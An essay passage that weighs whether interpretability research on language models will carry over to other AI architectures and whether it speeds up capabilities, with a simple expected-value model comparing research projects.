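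He concludes that a new paradigm would probably start where language models stop. This may be true of its abilities, but the new system wouldn't necessarily work the same way inside. Jet engines took over roughly where propellers reached their limits, but knowing how to shape a propeller helped with only some parts of a jet engine.

Research on language models would carry over better if the change were gradual. A commenter on the Redwood participant's post points out that developers can add new kinds of layer to a residual stream and later remove some of the old ones, so there may be no clear moment when a system stops being a language model. Researchers could then update their methods one change at a time. But this would also be the situation Ruthenis fears, in which everyone keeps relying on a conclusion without noticing that it is no longer true.

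If developers switched to a different kind of AI system soon, researchers would have little time to redo their work. For example, if the new system appears in three years and developers can train a large version within months, researchers will have to rely mostly on methods they already have.

### Could understanding speed up the danger?

Research that helps people understand networks can also help them build more powerful ones. A 2023 essay for a competition run by the funder Open Philanthropy argues that interpretability is dangerous if it helps people understand a model better without giving them a way to steer it. In its example, a laboratory does only interpretability research. The laboratory can't make anyone else's AI safer if it keeps its results secret, but if it shares them with leading AI companies, those companies may use the results to make their models more capable.

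In at least one clear case, a discovery about how transformers work helped people build an architecture that could compete with them. Researchers studying small transformers had found the attention heads that continue repeated text. In 2022, Daniel Fu, Tri Dao and colleagues used a task based on those heads to find out what state-space models lacked, then designed a new layer that could do the task.

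The essay also concludes that interpretability has so far been mostly ignored or not very useful. If so, it has done little to speed up AI, but also little to make it safer. Research useful enough to make AI much safer would probably also help people make it more capable.

When Olah helped found Anthropic in 2021, he accepted that his work would probably speed up AI somewhat, but he gave two reasons for working on large models anyway. First, he thought that other companies would build them regardless, and that safety researchers without access to the newest models would be one to three years behind. Second, he argued that if large models are dangerous in a way nobody can fix, people will agree to stop building them only if they see compelling evidence, which has to come from studying large models. Olah is not a neutral judge, because Anthropic sells large models. But his second reason doesn't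 depend on trusting Anthropic, since it would apply equally to outsiders who study open-weight models.

### How much depends on the route

A simple sum shows how these disagreements affect the value of the research. Let V be its value for advanced AI if language models turn out to be the route, p the chance that they are, and t the share of the value that carries over if they are not. Then

value = p·V + (1 − p)·t·V

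Suppose, for illustration, that V is 100 and t is 0.3. For someone who thinks p is 0.8, the value is 80 + 0.2 × 0.3 × 100 = 86. For someone who thinks p is 0.2, it is 20 + 0.8 × 0.3 × 100 = 44. The doubter should value the research about half as much as the believer, which is a large difference but much smaller than their fourfold difference over how likely the route is.

| Share that carries over (t) | Value if p = 0.8 | Value if p = 0.2 |
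|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 20 |
| 0.3 | 86 | 44 |
| 0.7 | 94 | 76 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 |

The two columns are equal only if everything learned from language models carries over to AI built another way. Nobody expects that, so the case for studying language models as preparation for advanced AI depends partly on how that AI is built. A value of 44 also doesn't justify the research by itself, because the same people might do something worth 60 instead.

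Any harm from faster AI development must be subtracted from these totals. If that harm is 20 however advanced AI is built, the values at t = 0.3 fall from 86 to 66 for the believer and from 44 to 24 for the doubter. The doubter loses nearly half the value, compared with less than a quarter for the believer, so doubters have more reason to worry about research that speeds up AI.

The share t also differs between projects. Suppose one project improves the monitoring of written reasoning, with V = 100 and t = 0.1, and another develops general ways to test explanations of networks, with V = 70 and t = 0.8. At p = 0.8, the monitoring project is worth 82 and the general one 67. At p = 0.2, they are worth 28 and 59. The general project is worth more whenever p is below about 0.6. So someone who agrees with LeCun or Byrnes can still have good reason to study language models, but should choose different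 projects from someone who expects language models to become AGI.
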